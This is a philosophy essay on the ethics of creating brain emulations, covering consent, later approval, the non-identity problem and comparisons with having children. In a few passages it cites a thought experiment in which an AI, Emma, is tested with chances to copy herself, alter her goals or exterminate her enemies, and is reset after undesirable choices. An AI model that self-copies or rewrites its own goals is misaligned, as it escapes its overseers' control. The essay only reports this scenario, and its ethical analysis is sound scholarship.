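One possible objection to the second step is that parents can predict much about a child from their own genes and circumstances. Singh answers that siblings often want very different things, children regularly defy their parents' expectations, and some people do not want to exist.

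The third step concerns what Singh calls objective hypothetical consent. A paternalist can presume it even from a smoker who will never want to quit, because the smoker ought to want to be healthy. Singh accepts such presumptions when they prevent harm, as with cigarette taxes. When no greater harm threatens, he thinks others may presume consent only to trivial harms, such as the mild shock that wakes the train passengers to see the sunset. Shiffrin similarly asks whether Unlucky's consent to the falling gold would have to be certain, rationally required or merely likely before anyone could presume it.

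People who think ordinary life is very good will dispute the third step, since they believe any reasonable person would accept the harms of such a life. Singh's best answer is that reasonable people disagree about this, and parents cannot tell in advance which view their child will take.

### The donor's answer as evidence

The clinic can judge whether the emulation would consent much better than a parent can judge whether a future child would. Mara has heard about the risks and said yes, and the emulation will start with her aims, fears and tastes. Shiffrin's presumption against consent to harmful gifts holds where people lack specific information about the recipient's will, and the clinic has plenty of that information.

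Singh considers a similar change to the story of the gold cubes, in which Wealthy knows some of the islanders so well that he is almost certain they would take the risk. Singh grants that this might reasonably affect how we judge Wealthy's act. Even if dropping the gold was still wrong, Wealthy might owe less compensation.

A donor's consent is strong evidence of what the emulation would have chosen only when the emulation closely resembles that single donor. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* describes a thought experiment in which OpenMind builds Emma from brain scans of thousands of eager volunteers and sets many of her parameters to averages across their brains. At first she can hardly think coherently. None of the volunteers is much like her, so their eagerness is poor evidence of what she would have chosen.

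The clinic also needs to ask Mara whether she would agree to be the one who wakes up in the computer, since that is what the emulation would be deciding. On Monday she agreed to be scanned and go home while somebody else woke up there, and a donor might gladly agree to that but refuse to be the emulation. So the clinic should ask her to suppose that she will wake without her body, that another woman will be living with her husband, and that she can never go back. If she still says yes, her answer is about the best evidence of this kind that the clinic can get.

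Knowing someone well still provides only evidence that they would consent. Suppose Mara is nearly certain, from knowing her sister well, that her sister would lend her the car. If Mara takes it without asking, she wrongs her sister less than a stranger would, and perhaps not at all in an emergency. But if her sister turns out to mind, Mara can't say "you agreed", as she could if her sister had handed her the keys. On Simmons's definition, consent requires her sister to give her the right to take the car, so Mara's prediction isn't consent even if it is correct.

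The same goes for the clinic. Because it cannot ask the emulation beforehand, a well-founded prediction may partly excuse it for going ahead, but the prediction does not bind the emulation. If Mara promised a year of bookkeeping, the emulation would very likely make the same promise, but the clinic would still have to ask for it. A refusal would only show that the prediction was wrong.

### Being glad afterwards

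The clinic can eventually learn what the emulation thinks of having been created. DeGrazia (2010), in *Is it wrong to impose the harms of human life?*, gives such attitudes a good deal of weight. He replies to the philosopher David Benatar, who argues that coming into existence is always a serious harm. Benatar thinks people overrate their lives because they are biased toward optimism, get used to bad conditions and compare themselves with others.

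DeGrazia accepts much of this psychology. But he argues that when a mature person values her life, she helps make it valuable for her, so there are limits to how wrong she can be about its value. He says that nearly everyone is glad to have come into being, and that overruling them all would be "value theory paternalism". He also suggests, without arguing for it, that prospective parents can often predict whether their children will have good lives. Still, he thinks many decisions to procreate, perhaps most, are irresponsible.

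In this argument, people's gladness helps to show that their lives are good. Singh gives reasons to reject the separate claim that it makes up for the missing consent. Consent is given to someone else and differs from endorsement, which is a person's own attitude. Someone can consent under duress to what she does not endorse, and presumably she can also endorse what she never consented to. Singh's doubt that later compensation can make a harmful act permissible seems to apply to later approval too. If a stranger secretly enrolled Mara in a dangerous drug trial that happened to cure her migraines, she might be delighted, but it would still have been wrong to enroll her.

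Later approval can also be mixed. In his doctoral thesis, *Life, Procreation, and Transcendence*, Singh (2018) describes himself as "a recovering anti-natalist". He now denies that procreation is wrong all things considered, citing dignity, meaning and the prospect that technology will reduce the harms of life. He writes that his own life has become much richer, but he still thinks it should not have been started. An emulation might have equally mixed views about its own creation.

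Pallies, in *Pessimism and Procreation*, offers a way around the problem of retroactivity by arguing that what matters is whether the person acting has good reason, at the time, to expect approval. Suppose you are watching a meteor shower late at night while your father, who has been ill, is asleep. Waking him will leave him worse off, but you know him well and are justified in believing he will be glad you did. Pallies thinks you may wake him, because your father's expected approval weakens the reason not to, though it is not itself a reason to wake him. The case resembles Mara's in that you cannot ask your father first without waking him.

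Pallies argues that, by the same reasoning, people could often be permitted to have children even if life left everyone somewhat worse off than never existing. He replies to Singh that parents do not need to know a child's unique aims. They need only be justified in thinking that the child will approve of having been born. Large surveys in which most people report being at least moderately satisfied with their lives give some support for thinking so.

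Pallies allows that expected approval can fail to justify an act. You may have no good grounds for expecting it, or the suffering may be too great, especially if the approval is only a whim. The approval may also count for little because it depends on ignorance or is inappropriate, as when someone is glad to suffer because he loathes himself. An emulation's expected approval could easily fail to justify an act for these reasons.

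### Enthusiasm that comes with the file

If Mara was excited on Monday, a faithful emulation will probably wake up excited. Its first reaction may be little more than her opinion repeated. How much the clinic can learn from it depends on how much likelier approval is if the emulation's life is good than if it is bad:

P(approves | good life) / P(approves | bad life).

A copy's approval on its first morning is weak evidence that its life is good whenever the scan has copied the donor's enthusiasm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that copies of an enthusiast approve that morning 98 per cent of the time if their lives are good and 95 per cent of the time if they are bad. The ratio is about 1.03, so approval barely changes the odds that the life is good. If the figures after a year are 90 and 30 per cent, the ratio is 3, and approval triples those odds.

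The emulation may also change its mind when it learns that it is the emulation. It remembers lying down in the clinic and expecting to go home after the scan. If it wakes in a convincing simulated room, it may at first think that the scan is over and it can leave, until a technician explains that the original woman went home a month ago. Any approval it gave before learning this was uninformed, so the clinic should ask again afterwards.

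An emulation may still be ignorant of some things after the explanation. The dying Mara's emulation may be overjoyed because it believes it has escaped death. Even the biostasis practitioners whom McKenzie and colleagues surveyed were divided over whether emulation would be genuine revival. If the new-person view is right, the emulation's belief is false, and its joy counts for less unless it would still be glad to exist after giving up that belief. It might be, since most people are glad to exist without thinking that anyone rescued them.

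The emulation's attachments could make it less likely to approve of having been created. Pallies imagines that you were nearly swapped at birth with another baby and would have had a better life if you had been. He thinks you can reasonably be glad that the swap didn't happen, because you care about the friends, family and projects you actually have. He argues that people approve of having been born partly for the same reason. But the people whom Mara's emulation loves are in Mara's life, so its attachments might make it wish for her life rather than feel glad of its own.

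A company that disliked these answers could keep the emulation from learning the truth. In the thought experiment about Emma, OpenMind finds that she does many bureaucratic tasks best when she believes she has just woken from a nap and is starting work after a nice vacation. If someone asked her then whether she was glad to exist, she might well say yes, but she would be wrong about almost everything about her situation.

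### Wishes that somebody else has chosen

Makers could also change the new being's wishes. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* describes a company, OpenMind, that tests Emma by giving her what look like chances to copy herself, modify her goals or exterminate her enemies. When she makes an undesirable choice, the company erases her memory, adjusts her parameters and tests her again. If the testers treated unhappiness about existing as another undesirable result, they could repeat this process until she approved of existing, and her approval would then be evidence that they had kept adjusting her.

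Bostrom and Shulman (2023) propose several tentative principles in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*. Nobody should use an AI for work without its informed consent if it is able to consent. But informed consent does not reliably protect even minds as capable as human adults, especially engineered ones. They do not think it is generally wrong to design a mind with specific motivations, and they say that minds able to evaluate their own creation should be likely to approve of it. But they advise against creating minds whose lives will probably be wretched, even if those minds would be glad of such lives.

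The last principle is needed because a mind's makers can get it to approve of its existence either by giving it a good life or by making it easier to please, and its approval alone is not enough to tell which they did. The warning also applies on the same-person view, because even if the emulation is Mara, she did not agree to have her standards lowered. Bostrom and Shulman themselves think that emulation can amount to survival.

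Exploiting consent doesn't require editing a mind. Bostrom and Shulman worry that an unusually compliant individual could copy itself, and that market demand could turn the copies into an enormous exploited underclass. A firm could scan a thousand volunteers and run a million copies of whoever complained least. Each copy would consent sincerely, with its character intact, but it would exist only because the firm had looked for someone who would say yes.

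Threats could also distort what an emulation reports. *Uploading Brain into Computer* discusses giving an emulation goals that the original person valued, and whether it would be ethical to terminate one that stopped working because it no longer saw the value. An emulation that knew it might be terminated for stopping would have a strong reason to say it still saw value in the work, even if it didn't.

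Bostrom and Shulman suggest a safeguard that lets earlier saved states of a digital mind review and veto later changes. The clinic could run Mara's untouched file and show it what the engineers had done to the edited version. It would probably notice changes that she would hate. But the reviewer would be another emulated person, created without being asked, to check how the clinic had treated the first. The reviewer would also share Mara's original enthusiasm, so it might miss whatever she had failed to consider on Monday.

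### A 5 per cent risk

Suppose the clinic expects a 5 per cent chance that the emulation will suffer severe distress, and Mara says that she would accept this risk for herself. Let the distress count as a loss of 100 to whoever suffers it, and let a finished book be worth 10 to Mara. The expected loss is

0.05 × 100 = 5,

which is less than 10, so the gamble makes sense if she both runs the risk and gets the book. If the emulation is somebody else, it bears the expected loss of 5 while Mara gains 10. Whether the gamble is good for the emulation depends on what else its life contains, which was no part of her calculation. If those other things are worth only 3 to it, the emulation can expect to lose by the deal, even though the two of them together come out ahead.

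Even if the emulation's own prospects are better than that, a guardian should be more careful with someone else's safety than with her own. A mother may climb a cliff without ropes, but not while carrying her toddler. Mara's answer suggests that a being with her temperament would accept the same odds on the same terms. That helps the clinic predict what the emulation would say, but the emulation has not accepted them.

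Expected approval is not decisive either. Nineteen out of twenty such emulations might be glad that the clinic went ahead, but that would be little comfort to the twentieth if it were in distress. Much depends on how long the distress would last. A 5 per cent chance of distress that staff would notice and stop within a minute is very different from the same chance of distress that could last for years.

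It also matters how many emulations the clinic runs. If it starts twenty and their faults are independent, the chance that at least one suffers severe distress is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

If a clinic runs a hundred emulations from one scan, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of a fault that makes it suffer, the chance that at least one suffers is over 99 per cent. If the fault would lie in the scan itself, there is instead a 5 per cent chance that all of them suffer. Mara was imagining a single emulation that would probably not suffer, and nobody asked her about the near certainty that at least one of a hundred would.

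Mara's answer would be more useful to the clinic if she said no. If she would refuse a 5 per cent risk for herself, the clinic has excellent evidence that the emulation would refuse it too, and should not start the software. Her acceptance would show that someone like her might find the risk tolerable, but the clinic would still have to justify imposing it on the emulation.

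## The non-identity problem applied to emulations

Suppose Mara's emulation has constant headaches because the clinic recorded her brain with a crude scanner. When the emulation complains, the clinic replies that a better scanner would have produced someone else, so this emulation has lost nothing. The reply seems evasive, but it is hard to say what is wrong with it. This is the non-identity problem, which philosophers know from debates about having children. The problem is to explain whom, if anyone, an act wrongs when it gives someone a poor but worthwhile life and any better act would have created a different person.

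### The girl who could have waited

In *The Non-Identity Problem*, Parfit (1984) imagines a girl of 14 who chooses to have a child. Because she is so young, she gives her son a bad start with lifelong effects, though his life is still worth living. If she had waited several years, she would have had a different child and given that child a better start. Most people think she should have waited, and the obvious reason is that having a child so early was worse for her child.

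Parfit argues that this reason fails. Waiting could not have given the girl's son a better start, because each person grew from one particular egg and sperm, and he would never have existed if she had waited. The phrase "her child" can also mean whichever child she has, and in that sense waiting would have been better for her child. But that is like praising a general whose side always wins because he changes sides whenever he is about to lose.

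The argument that she wronged nobody can be set out in steps:

1. If the girl had waited, her son would never have existed.
2. His life is worth living, so existing is not worse for him than never existing.
3. So having him early did not make him worse off than he would otherwise have been.
4. An act wrongs someone only if it makes that person worse off than he would otherwise have been.
5. So the girl did not wrong her son.
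6. An act is wrong only if it wrongs somebody, and nobody else suffers in this case.
7. So the girl did nothing wrong.

Few people accept the conclusion, but each premise is appealing. *Children's rights and the non-identity problem* (Magnusson, 2018) reduces the puzzle to three assumptions that cannot all be true: that the girl's act is objectionable, that an objectionable act must wrong a particular person, and that wronging someone means making them worse off. Most responses reject one of them.

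### Three choices at the clinic

Whether the argument applies to an emulation depends on the options the clinic is choosing between. Parfit distinguishes choices that affect only how well people fare, choices that affect which people exist, and choices that affect how many people exist. A number can represent an emulation's welfare over its whole running life, with a number below zero meaning that the life is not worth living.

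In the first case, the clinic can scan Mara now with a coarse scanner or in five years with a better one. Builders of emulations will face some version of this choice. *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) lists ion concentrations and receptor densities among the components of a brain's state, and a coarse scanner might miss some of them. Suppose the coarse scan would result in headaches, a patchy memory and a lifetime welfare of 20, while the later scan would result in a lifetime welfare of 80.

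If the emulation is Mara, she exists whichever scanner the clinic uses, and she loses 60 by not waiting. If it is someone new, the choice of scanner probably changes who exists. The two files would be separate recordings of a brain that had changed between scans. If an emulation comes from one particular file as a child comes from one particular egg and sperm, the better scan would have produced somebody else, and the clinic is in the same position as the girl.

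That "probably" is needed because nobody has established what an emulation's origin is. Parfit could call his claim about conception uncontroversial because people who disagree about what is possible can still agree that a later conception would in fact have produced another child. Wolf doubts even this in *Do Future Persons Presently Have Alternate Possible Identities?*, arguing that our standards for who someone might have been are too vague for such fine distinctions, and that the same child could be born impaired or healthy. The argument looks stronger for emulations than for children, because two scans of Mara five years apart share almost all her memories, while two siblings share none. If Wolf is right, the emulation with headaches could truthfully say that the clinic should have waited and scanned *it* properly.

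The second choice concerns a scan already in storage. The clinic can start it this year, for a lifetime welfare of 50, or in ten years, when cheaper computers will allow richer surroundings and a welfare of 70. If the emulation is Mara, the delay affects only how well she fares, and the same is probably true if it is someone new. The file lasts, unlike eggs and sperm, which soon die. As Kent points out, an emulation will begin with the same memories and attitudes whether it runs now or in the distant future. The closest comparison is a frozen embryo, which would presumably become the same child whether doctors implanted it now or in ten years.

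Someone could object that the clinic might run the file in both years and produce two emulations, so the file cannot settle which emulation is which. Identical twins raise the same difficulty, since they grow from a single pair of cells. Parfit accepts this and says he needs only the claim that nobody could have grown from a different pair. Anyone who holds that each start creates someone different needs to explain why the start matters more than the file. Until somebody does, the clinic has a weak case for saying that an emulation started too early would not have existed if the clinic had waited.

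In the third choice, the clinic will run one file this afternoon, in either a poor environment (20) or a good one (80). The figures match those for the two scanners, but on both views the same emulation exists either way, just as the same child could grow up in a damp flat or a dry one.

| Choice | Welfare | If the emulation is Mara | If the emulation is someone new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse scan now, or better scan in five years | 20 or 80 | Changes only how well she fares | Probably changes who exists |
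| Start a stored scan this year, or in ten years | 50 or 70 | Changes only how well she fares | Changes only how well it fares, if the file settles who it is |
| Poor environment, or good environment | 20 or 80 | Changes only how well she fares | Changes only how well it fares |

A subtler excuse for the poor environment is that the emulation might grow attached to what it finds there. McMahan's *It Might Have Been!* describes someone who would have become a concert pianist but for an injury before birth. Her hands were always clumsy, so she never wanted to play, and she became a philosophy professor. The life she missed would have been better, but it would have contained almost nothing she now cares about, so she can reasonably not regret missing it. But the professor formed her wishes after the injury, whereas Mara's emulation arrives with its wishes already formed. If its surroundings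 make writing impossible, they frustrate a wish it has had from the start.

### Consent or non-identity, but not both

If an emulation has headaches because the clinic used a coarse scan, the clinic could defend itself by pointing to the consent form, or by arguing that the emulation would not otherwise have existed. The clinic may want to use both defences, but they seem to conflict, because the first treats the emulation as the person who signed the form and the second treats it as a new being.

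If the emulation is Mara, the signature may well be its own. Parfit's girl says that even if having a child now is worse for her, that is her affair, and Mara could say the same about accepting the coarse scanner. But Mara existed before the scan and would have existed without it, so the clinic can make her worse off in the ordinary way. If it hid that a better scanner was coming, it made her worse off by 60 without her informed consent.

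If the emulation is someone new, the clinic can argue that the early scan did not make it worse off, because it would not otherwise have existed. But then it was Mara who signed the form, not the emulation. Parfit's answer to the girl was that the decision was not entirely her affair, because she should also think of her child, and on the new-person view the same applies to Mara. The clinic cannot consistently make this argument and also tell the emulation that it agreed to the scan, because that would treat the emulation as both a new person and Mara.

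The clinic's lawyer might reply that the clinic needs only one excuse. If the emulation is Mara, she consented, and if it is someone new, it has no grounds for complaint. It must be one or the other, so the clinic need not find out which. This argument has some force for the choice between scanners but none for the choice between environments. A new person in the poor environment would still have existed in the good one and never consented to anything, so the clinic has no excuse. Even if the emulation is Mara, the clinic could be at fault, because she agreed to a scan and may never have heard about the environment. Starting a stored file too early is almost as hard to defend.

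Lewis's view might let the clinic argue in its defense both that the emulation signed the form and that she owes her separate existence to the clinic's running the file. On his view, the emulation is a person who shares her earlier life with the donor, so she took part in the signing. And if the clinic had never run the file, there would have been only one person, the woman who went home.

Neither excuse is strong. As explained above in the discussion of Lewis's view, Mara could accept before the split only that one of the two people would wake in the computer. The claim that the emulation would not otherwise have existed is also doubtful. Lewis held that what might have happened to someone depends on what happens to her counterparts, the people most like her in other possible histories. If the clinic had lost the file, the one woman who went home would have shared her whole past up to the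 scan with both of the actual people, so she seems to be as good a counterpart of the emulation as of the donor. The emulation could then say, "I might have gone home." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* reports that some philosophers have used counterparts in this way to answer the problem about children.

When Mara is dying and the scan destroys her brain, the non-identity problem hardly arises on Lewis's view, because there is only one person throughout and she existed before the scan.

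The clinic could instead appeal to Parfit's own theory of identity. On that theory, the emulation of the healthy Mara is not strictly Mara, so it would not have existed without the scan. But it has the psychological links to her that matter in survival, and perhaps her consent passes along those links. However, the clinic would then be ignoring the strict fact about identity when it discusses consent and relying on it when it discusses harm. If links of memory and character are enough to bind the emulation to a promise, they should also be enough to connect it with the healthier emulation that Mara could have had instead.

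McMahan does not go quite that far. He argues that being the same person isn't enough to make a missed life worth regretting, but allows that it may be necessary. Parfit thinks non-identity makes no difference to the strength of an objection to an act. So anyone who accepts both of Parfit's theories can use the two excuses together, but the one based on non-identity has no force.

### Harm without being made worse off

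For the rest of the scanner discussion, suppose that the emulation is a new being and that the better scan would have produced somebody else. One answer to the clinic is that the clinic can harm the emulation without making it worse off than it would otherwise have been. Shiffrin's account of harm allows this, and Harman (2004) uses a similar account in *Can We Harm and Benefit in Creating?* to solve the non-identity problem. Harman argues that an act harms people if it causes them pain, early death, bodily damage or deformity, even if they would not have existed without it.

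The clinic will point out that it also gave the emulation everything good in its life. Harman replies that waiting would have given someone else comparable goods without comparable harms. The benefits roughly cancel, so the only thing left to justify the headaches and patchy memory is the wish to avoid a five-year wait, which isn't enough.

Harman's two mothers correspond to the two versions of Mara's case. Tammy has a temporary condition that will make any child she conceives now deaf. It will clear up in two months, but she conceives at once. Patty has the same condition permanently. Harman thinks both women harm their children, but Tammy acts worse because she only had to wait. Healthy Mara is in Tammy's position, and dying Mara, who can have a coarse scan or none, is in Patty's. For Harman, whether Patty may conceive depends on how tragic it would be for her not to. Dying Mara's hope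 that the emulation will be her complicates the same question in her case, because if the emulation is someone new, she loses less by refusing the scan than she thinks.

Harman's account is particularly hard to apply to emulations because it measures harm against the healthy state of an organism of the relevant species, and an emulation is not an organism. If the standard is a healthy human body, every emulation counts as severely damaged, including the one with a welfare of 80. If the standard is a normally working human mind, the coarse scan is harmful and the good one is not. That seems right, but the choice of standard would need a defense.

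Hanser (2009), in *Harming and Procreating*, raises two broader objections. One is that a harm does not become wrong merely because you could have given somebody else the same benefit harmlessly. Suppose you can save only one of two people. You could save the first unharmed, but saving the second would require breaking their arm. You may still save the second. This weakens Harman's argument about parallel benefits, but it does little to defend the clinic, because breaking the arm saves a life, whereas nobody needed saving from nonexistence.

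Hanser's other objection is that causing a bad condition is not always harming. A surgeon who improves a patient's sight from 20/250 to 20/200 causes her to have 20/200 vision, which is still poor, but has plainly helped her. Hanser concludes that harming must involve some comparison. You harm someone if the fact that you did one thing rather than another helps explain why they are in a bad state rather than a better one of the same kind. The explanation may have several steps. People who bury nuclear waste in an earthquake zone harm those it poisons centuries later, even if the victims owe their existence to the energy policy. The burial explains why there was waste in the ground, and the waste explains why the victims are ill rather than well.

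By this test, the parents of a child with an inherited disability may not have harmed him, since nothing they did explains why he is disabled rather than healthy. Hanser draws a similar distinction in the case of a doctor who wakes a patient from an otherwise permanent coma into lasting mild pain. The doctor has done harm, perhaps justifiably, if the procedure injured the patient, but Hanser is inclined to say the doctor has done no harm if the pain comes from a condition the patient already had.

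So the cause of the headaches matters. If Mara has migraines and the scan copied them accurately, the clinic is like the doctor whose patient was already ill. If the headaches come from chemistry that the scanner missed, the clinic looks more like the doctor who caused an injury. This second comparison is slightly weak, because waiting would have produced a different file rather than a fuller version of this one. It is much stronger if technicians made a good scan and then compressed the file to save storage. The emulation is then in pain because of what they did to the file it came from, so they have harmed it on Hanser's account as well as Harman's.

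### Claims that begin when the emulation does

Magnusson keeps the ordinary idea of harm but denies that wronging people requires harming them. He borrows a case from the philosopher James Woodward, in which an airline refuses to sell Smith a ticket because he is black, and the plane then crashes, killing everyone aboard. The airline wronged Smith even though its refusal happened to save his life.

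Magnusson argues that children have a right to be born into conditions that can satisfy their basic interests, such as health, shelter, protection from abuse and adequate care. Nobody has this right before existing, but he calls a possible child a contingent future right-holder, meaning that it will have the right from the start if its parents create it. The parents can foresee whether creating the child will violate that right.

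The list would need changing for an emulation, which has no use for food but needs reliable computing, company, freedom from constant pain and some way to refuse what people do to it. If a life with these things scores at least 30, then using the coarse scan, which gives 20, wrongs the emulation. The fact that it would not otherwise have existed no more excuses this than the plane crash excused the airline. But if the coarse scan gave 35, there would be nothing wrong with using it on this account, although waiting would still have given 80. People who think the clinic should wait even then need another reason.

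Parfit's main objection is that the supposed victim can waive the right. When a British politician welcomed a fall in teenage pregnancies, a middle-aged man wrote angrily to *The Times* that his own mother had been 14 when he was born. His early years had been hard, but he was glad to be alive. Parfit thinks such a man could waive his right, and the objection to his mother's act could then not rest on that right.

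Magnusson replies that later consent justifies less than it appears to. If doctors save an unconscious man's life and he objects on waking, for religious reasons they could not have known about, his objection does not show that they acted wrongly, so it is hard to see why his approval would have shown that they acted rightly. Magnusson also compares agreeing in advance to a deprived life, when the only alternative is no life, with handing over money at gunpoint. This comparison is less convincing, since never existing is not a threat to anyone. The first argument matters for emulations because, if later consent were enough, a clinic could select donors who readily waive their rights.

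The rights account may also condemn too much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions an enslaved couple whose child is certain to be born a slave. The child's rights will be violated, yet it seems harsh to say that the couple do wrong by having a child. Similarly, if early scanners are all coarse, a strict right to good conditions would forbid the first emulations. But a clinic's interest in going ahead is much weaker than a couple's interest in having a family, so the prohibition may be reasonable for clinics even if it is harsh on parents.

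### A better outcome that is better for nobody

Parfit gives up the idea that an act is wrong only if it wrongs somebody. For cases in which the same number of people will exist either way, he proposes a principle he calls Q, under which it is worse if those who live are worse off than those who would have lived. A life at 80 is better than a life at 20, so the clinic should wait. The philosopher Julian Savulescu defends a related principle, procreative beneficence, under which parents should select the child they expect to have the best life, out of those they could have.

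This explains the judgment about the scanners simply, and it works whether the coarse scan gives 20 or 35. But it gives the emulation no complaint of its own. Parfit says the objection to the girl's choice concerns what she could have done for another child, not what she did to this one. Similarly, the emulation might agree that waiting would have been better and still be glad that the clinic did not wait.

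Impersonal principles are also demanding. If Mara's emulation would score 80 and her cheerful neighbour's would score 90, a clinic with room for only one should apparently turn Mara away. On Harman's account, we have strong reasons to avoid serious harm but much weaker ones to create the happiest possible person, so this result doesn't follow.

Parfit uses two medical programmes, only one of which the government can afford, to test whether it matters that a bad outcome is bad for somebody in particular. The first would treat a condition in pregnant women, so that 1,000 children a year who would have had a disability are born without it. The second would advise women with another condition to postpone conception, so that 1,000 healthy children are born each year instead of 1,000 different children with the disability. Parfit judges the programmes equally worthwhile, and he calls this the No-Difference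 View. On that view, a charity would do as much good by moving 1,000 emulations from poor environments to good ones before they start as by persuading 1,000 donors to wait for a better scanner. In both cases, 1,000 lives would each be better, by the same amount, than the life that would otherwise have been lived.

Some people will think that the emulations in the poor environments have a stronger claim on the charity, since it could make *them* better off. McMahan notes that most people also find it worse to injure an embryo than to choose an already injured embryo from a pair of identical twins. But the same distinction could arise with files. One clinic might damage its only copy of Mara's scan and run it, while another with two copies, one already damaged, carelessly runs the damaged one. If the copies count as twins, the second clinic has made nobody worse off. It is hard to believe that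 having a backup makes such a large moral difference, which gives some support to the No-Difference View, at least for emulations.

Q does not cover choices that affect how many people exist. Suppose that for the price of one good scan the clinic could make five coarse ones. The five lives would have a total welfare of 100, compared with 80 for the single life. A principle of maximising total welfare favours making the five emulations with headaches, and with enough copies it would favour lives barely above zero. Parfit called the general form of this result the repugnant conclusion. Maximising average welfare avoids it but gives the wrong answer for some lives that are not worth living, as an example below shows. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Parfit proposed in 2017 that an outcome is better in one way if it benefits people more in total, and better in another way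 if it benefits each person more. Making five emulations is better in the first way and making one is better in the second, but Parfit's proposal does not specify how to weigh the two.

### Accepting that nobody did wrong

David Boonin accepts the argument's conclusion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that the girl did nothing wrong as long as her son's life is worth living and nobody else is affected. On this view, people think otherwise because a low quality of life usually means that somebody made a person worse off. They still see a wrong out of habit in the unusual cases where nobody did. By the same reasoning, the clinic may use its coarse scanner, because 20 is better than nothing and this emulation could not have had more.

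Boonin's position is consistent and explains the intuition without dismissing it as foolish. But many philosophers have kept the distinction in mind for forty years and still think that the girl should wait. His position also has to cover a harder case from Gregory Kavka, in which a couple accept $50,000 to conceive a child and hand it over at birth as a slave. The child suffers but still has a life worth living, and without the contract this particular child would very probably never have existed. If the couple did nothing wrong, neither does a company that scans a donor solely to fill an order for a worker who can never leave.

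Even if we accept that result, it permits little. It excuses the coarse scan, because the better one would have produced someone else, but not running the file in a poor environment, compressing it, or ignoring the emulation's complaints afterwards. A maker who relied on Boonin would need to show, for each thing that went wrong, that this emulation could not have existed without it. Parents can often show this about their child's genes, but the maker of an emulation can rarely show it about anything except the scan, because the maker controls so much of what happens afterwards.

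### A life that is not worth living

The coarse scan could also be much worse, so that the emulation's distress outweighs everything good in its life and its lifetime welfare is −10. The clinic can then no longer say that existing is no worse for the emulation than never existing. Boonin's acceptance does not extend to this case. The clinic also acts wrongly under every other answer: the emulation suffers serious harm without compensating good, its basic interests go unmet, and the world contains more misery than before.

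David Heyd is the exception, because he thinks nobody can compare even a terrible life with never existing. He concludes that creating a miserable person cannot harm that person and is not wrong, though he does not call it permissible either, because he places such choices outside ordinary ethics. But the case against the clinic does not depend on that comparison. Williams and Harris (2014), in *On threshold harms in non-identity cases*, argue that the interests of those we might create give us good reasons not to create people whose lives would be less than worth living. McMahan likewise rejects the idea that interests don't count when they exist only because of our act. If such interests did not count, there would be no reason to avoid creating someone who would do nothing but suffer.

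Average welfare is a poor guide here. If a server already holds a thousand emulations with a welfare of −20 each, starting another at −10 raises the average but doesn't make things better. Parfit used a similar case against the averaging principle.

If the emulation is Mara, she can consent for herself. Healthy Mara's life before the scan may have been worth 60. Adding −10 leaves her whole life well worth living, and on Lewis's view the same is true of the emulation, because its life includes her childhood. But the clinic did not provide that childhood. It added only the −10, and it needs informed agreement to exactly that. Dying Mara presumably agreed because she hoped for more life worth having. If the clinic knows that the added life will be worth −10, starting the emulation is not a rescue, whether the emulation is Mara or someone else.

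The total also does not determine when an emulation should be stopped. Suppose the first year contributes −40, and engineers then repair the fault, so that the remaining years will contribute 30. The life as a whole comes to −10, and if the clinic knew this beforehand, it should not have started the emulation. After the repair, though, only the 30 is still to come. Magnusson cites the view that people set a higher standard for starting a life than for continuing one, and in this case the two decisions have different answers. The emulation can say both that the clinic should never have started it and that the clinic must not switch it off now.

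## Whether objecting to emulations means objecting to having children

Someone might oppose running Mara's file because the emulation cannot agree to exist and may suffer. But no child agrees to exist either, and every child may suffer. According to the parity objection, anyone who condemns emulation on these grounds must also condemn having children. It matters only on the new-person view, since on the same-person view the clinic creates nobody. In steps:

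1. Suppose it is wrong to start an emulation because the new being has not consented, or because it may suffer.
2. Children have not consented to being born, and they may suffer too.
3. So having children is wrong for the same reason.
4. But having children is usually permissible.
5. So neither the missing consent nor the risk of suffering is enough to make starting an emulation wrong.

An anti-natalist will accept the first three steps and reject the fourth. Anyone else who opposes emulation has to find a difference between emulation and having children that the second step leaves out.

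Chomanski (2021), in *Anti-natalism and the Creation of Artificial Minds*, examines three authors' arguments against creating AI that might be conscious. He finds that each argument, applied consistently, commits its author to anti-natalism, at least in the sense that procreation is "at best, morally problematic". Some opponents of conscious AI could accept that conclusion. Shiffrin already holds much the same view of procreation but still thinks people may have children.

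Chomanski also argues that anti-natalists can accept the creation of some conscious artificial minds. Many anti-natalists object to features of human life that a differently designed mind might not share.

Metzinger calls for a moratorium on artificial consciousness. *On the ethics of constructing conscious AI* (2023) summarizes his reasoning as being that engineers who give a system the capacity for negative experiences have supplied the critical ingredient of suffering. Parents give their children the same capacity. But in *Artificial suffering* (2021), Metzinger wants researchers to keep refining the ban as they learn more, and allows that it might end before 2050 or continue after it. A temporary ban is easier to reconcile with having children than a permanent one, because people know a great deal about what children's lives are like and almost nothing about what an artificial mind's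 life would be like.

*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* suggests that if general intelligence tends to ruin the species that has it, creating a new generally intelligent species may harm its members. This objection is harder to limit to emulations, because human parents also create generally intelligent beings. If the defect lies in the intelligence, the objection should count against having children too.

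Some objections to creating minds do not apply to ordinary parents. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* lists several that apply to OpenMind, the company that makes Emma. OpenMind may have to create and destroy many unaligned versions of her to get one it can use. It puts her through many millennia of mental processing, so the harms are far greater than those of a typical human life. And a company has no welfare of its own, whereas raising children is an important part of a good life for many people. Someone can condemn OpenMind for these reasons without having any sympathy for anti-natalism.

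Most of these reasons would not apply to a careful clinic. It copies one fully formed adult, so it need not discard earlier versions or train anybody for millennia. The clinic has no welfare either, but Mara does, and having an emulation may matter to her even if she never brings it up as a child. Anyone who still thinks the clinic would act wrongly must appeal to consent or risk, and then the parity objection applies again.

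### Benatar's asymmetry

Benatar, who thinks that coming into existence is always a harm, accepts the comparison with children and condemns both. In *Better Never to Have Been* (2006) he applies his view to all sentient beings, which would include a conscious emulation. His argument has four claims:

1. It is bad when somebody feels pain.
2. It is good when somebody feels pleasure.
3. It is good when there is no pain, even if there is nobody to benefit from being spared it.
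4. When there is no pleasure, that is bad only if somebody exists who is missing out on it.

For Mara's file, the comparison looks like this:

| | The clinic runs the file | Nobody ever runs it |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | Bad | Good |
| Pleasure | Good | Not bad |

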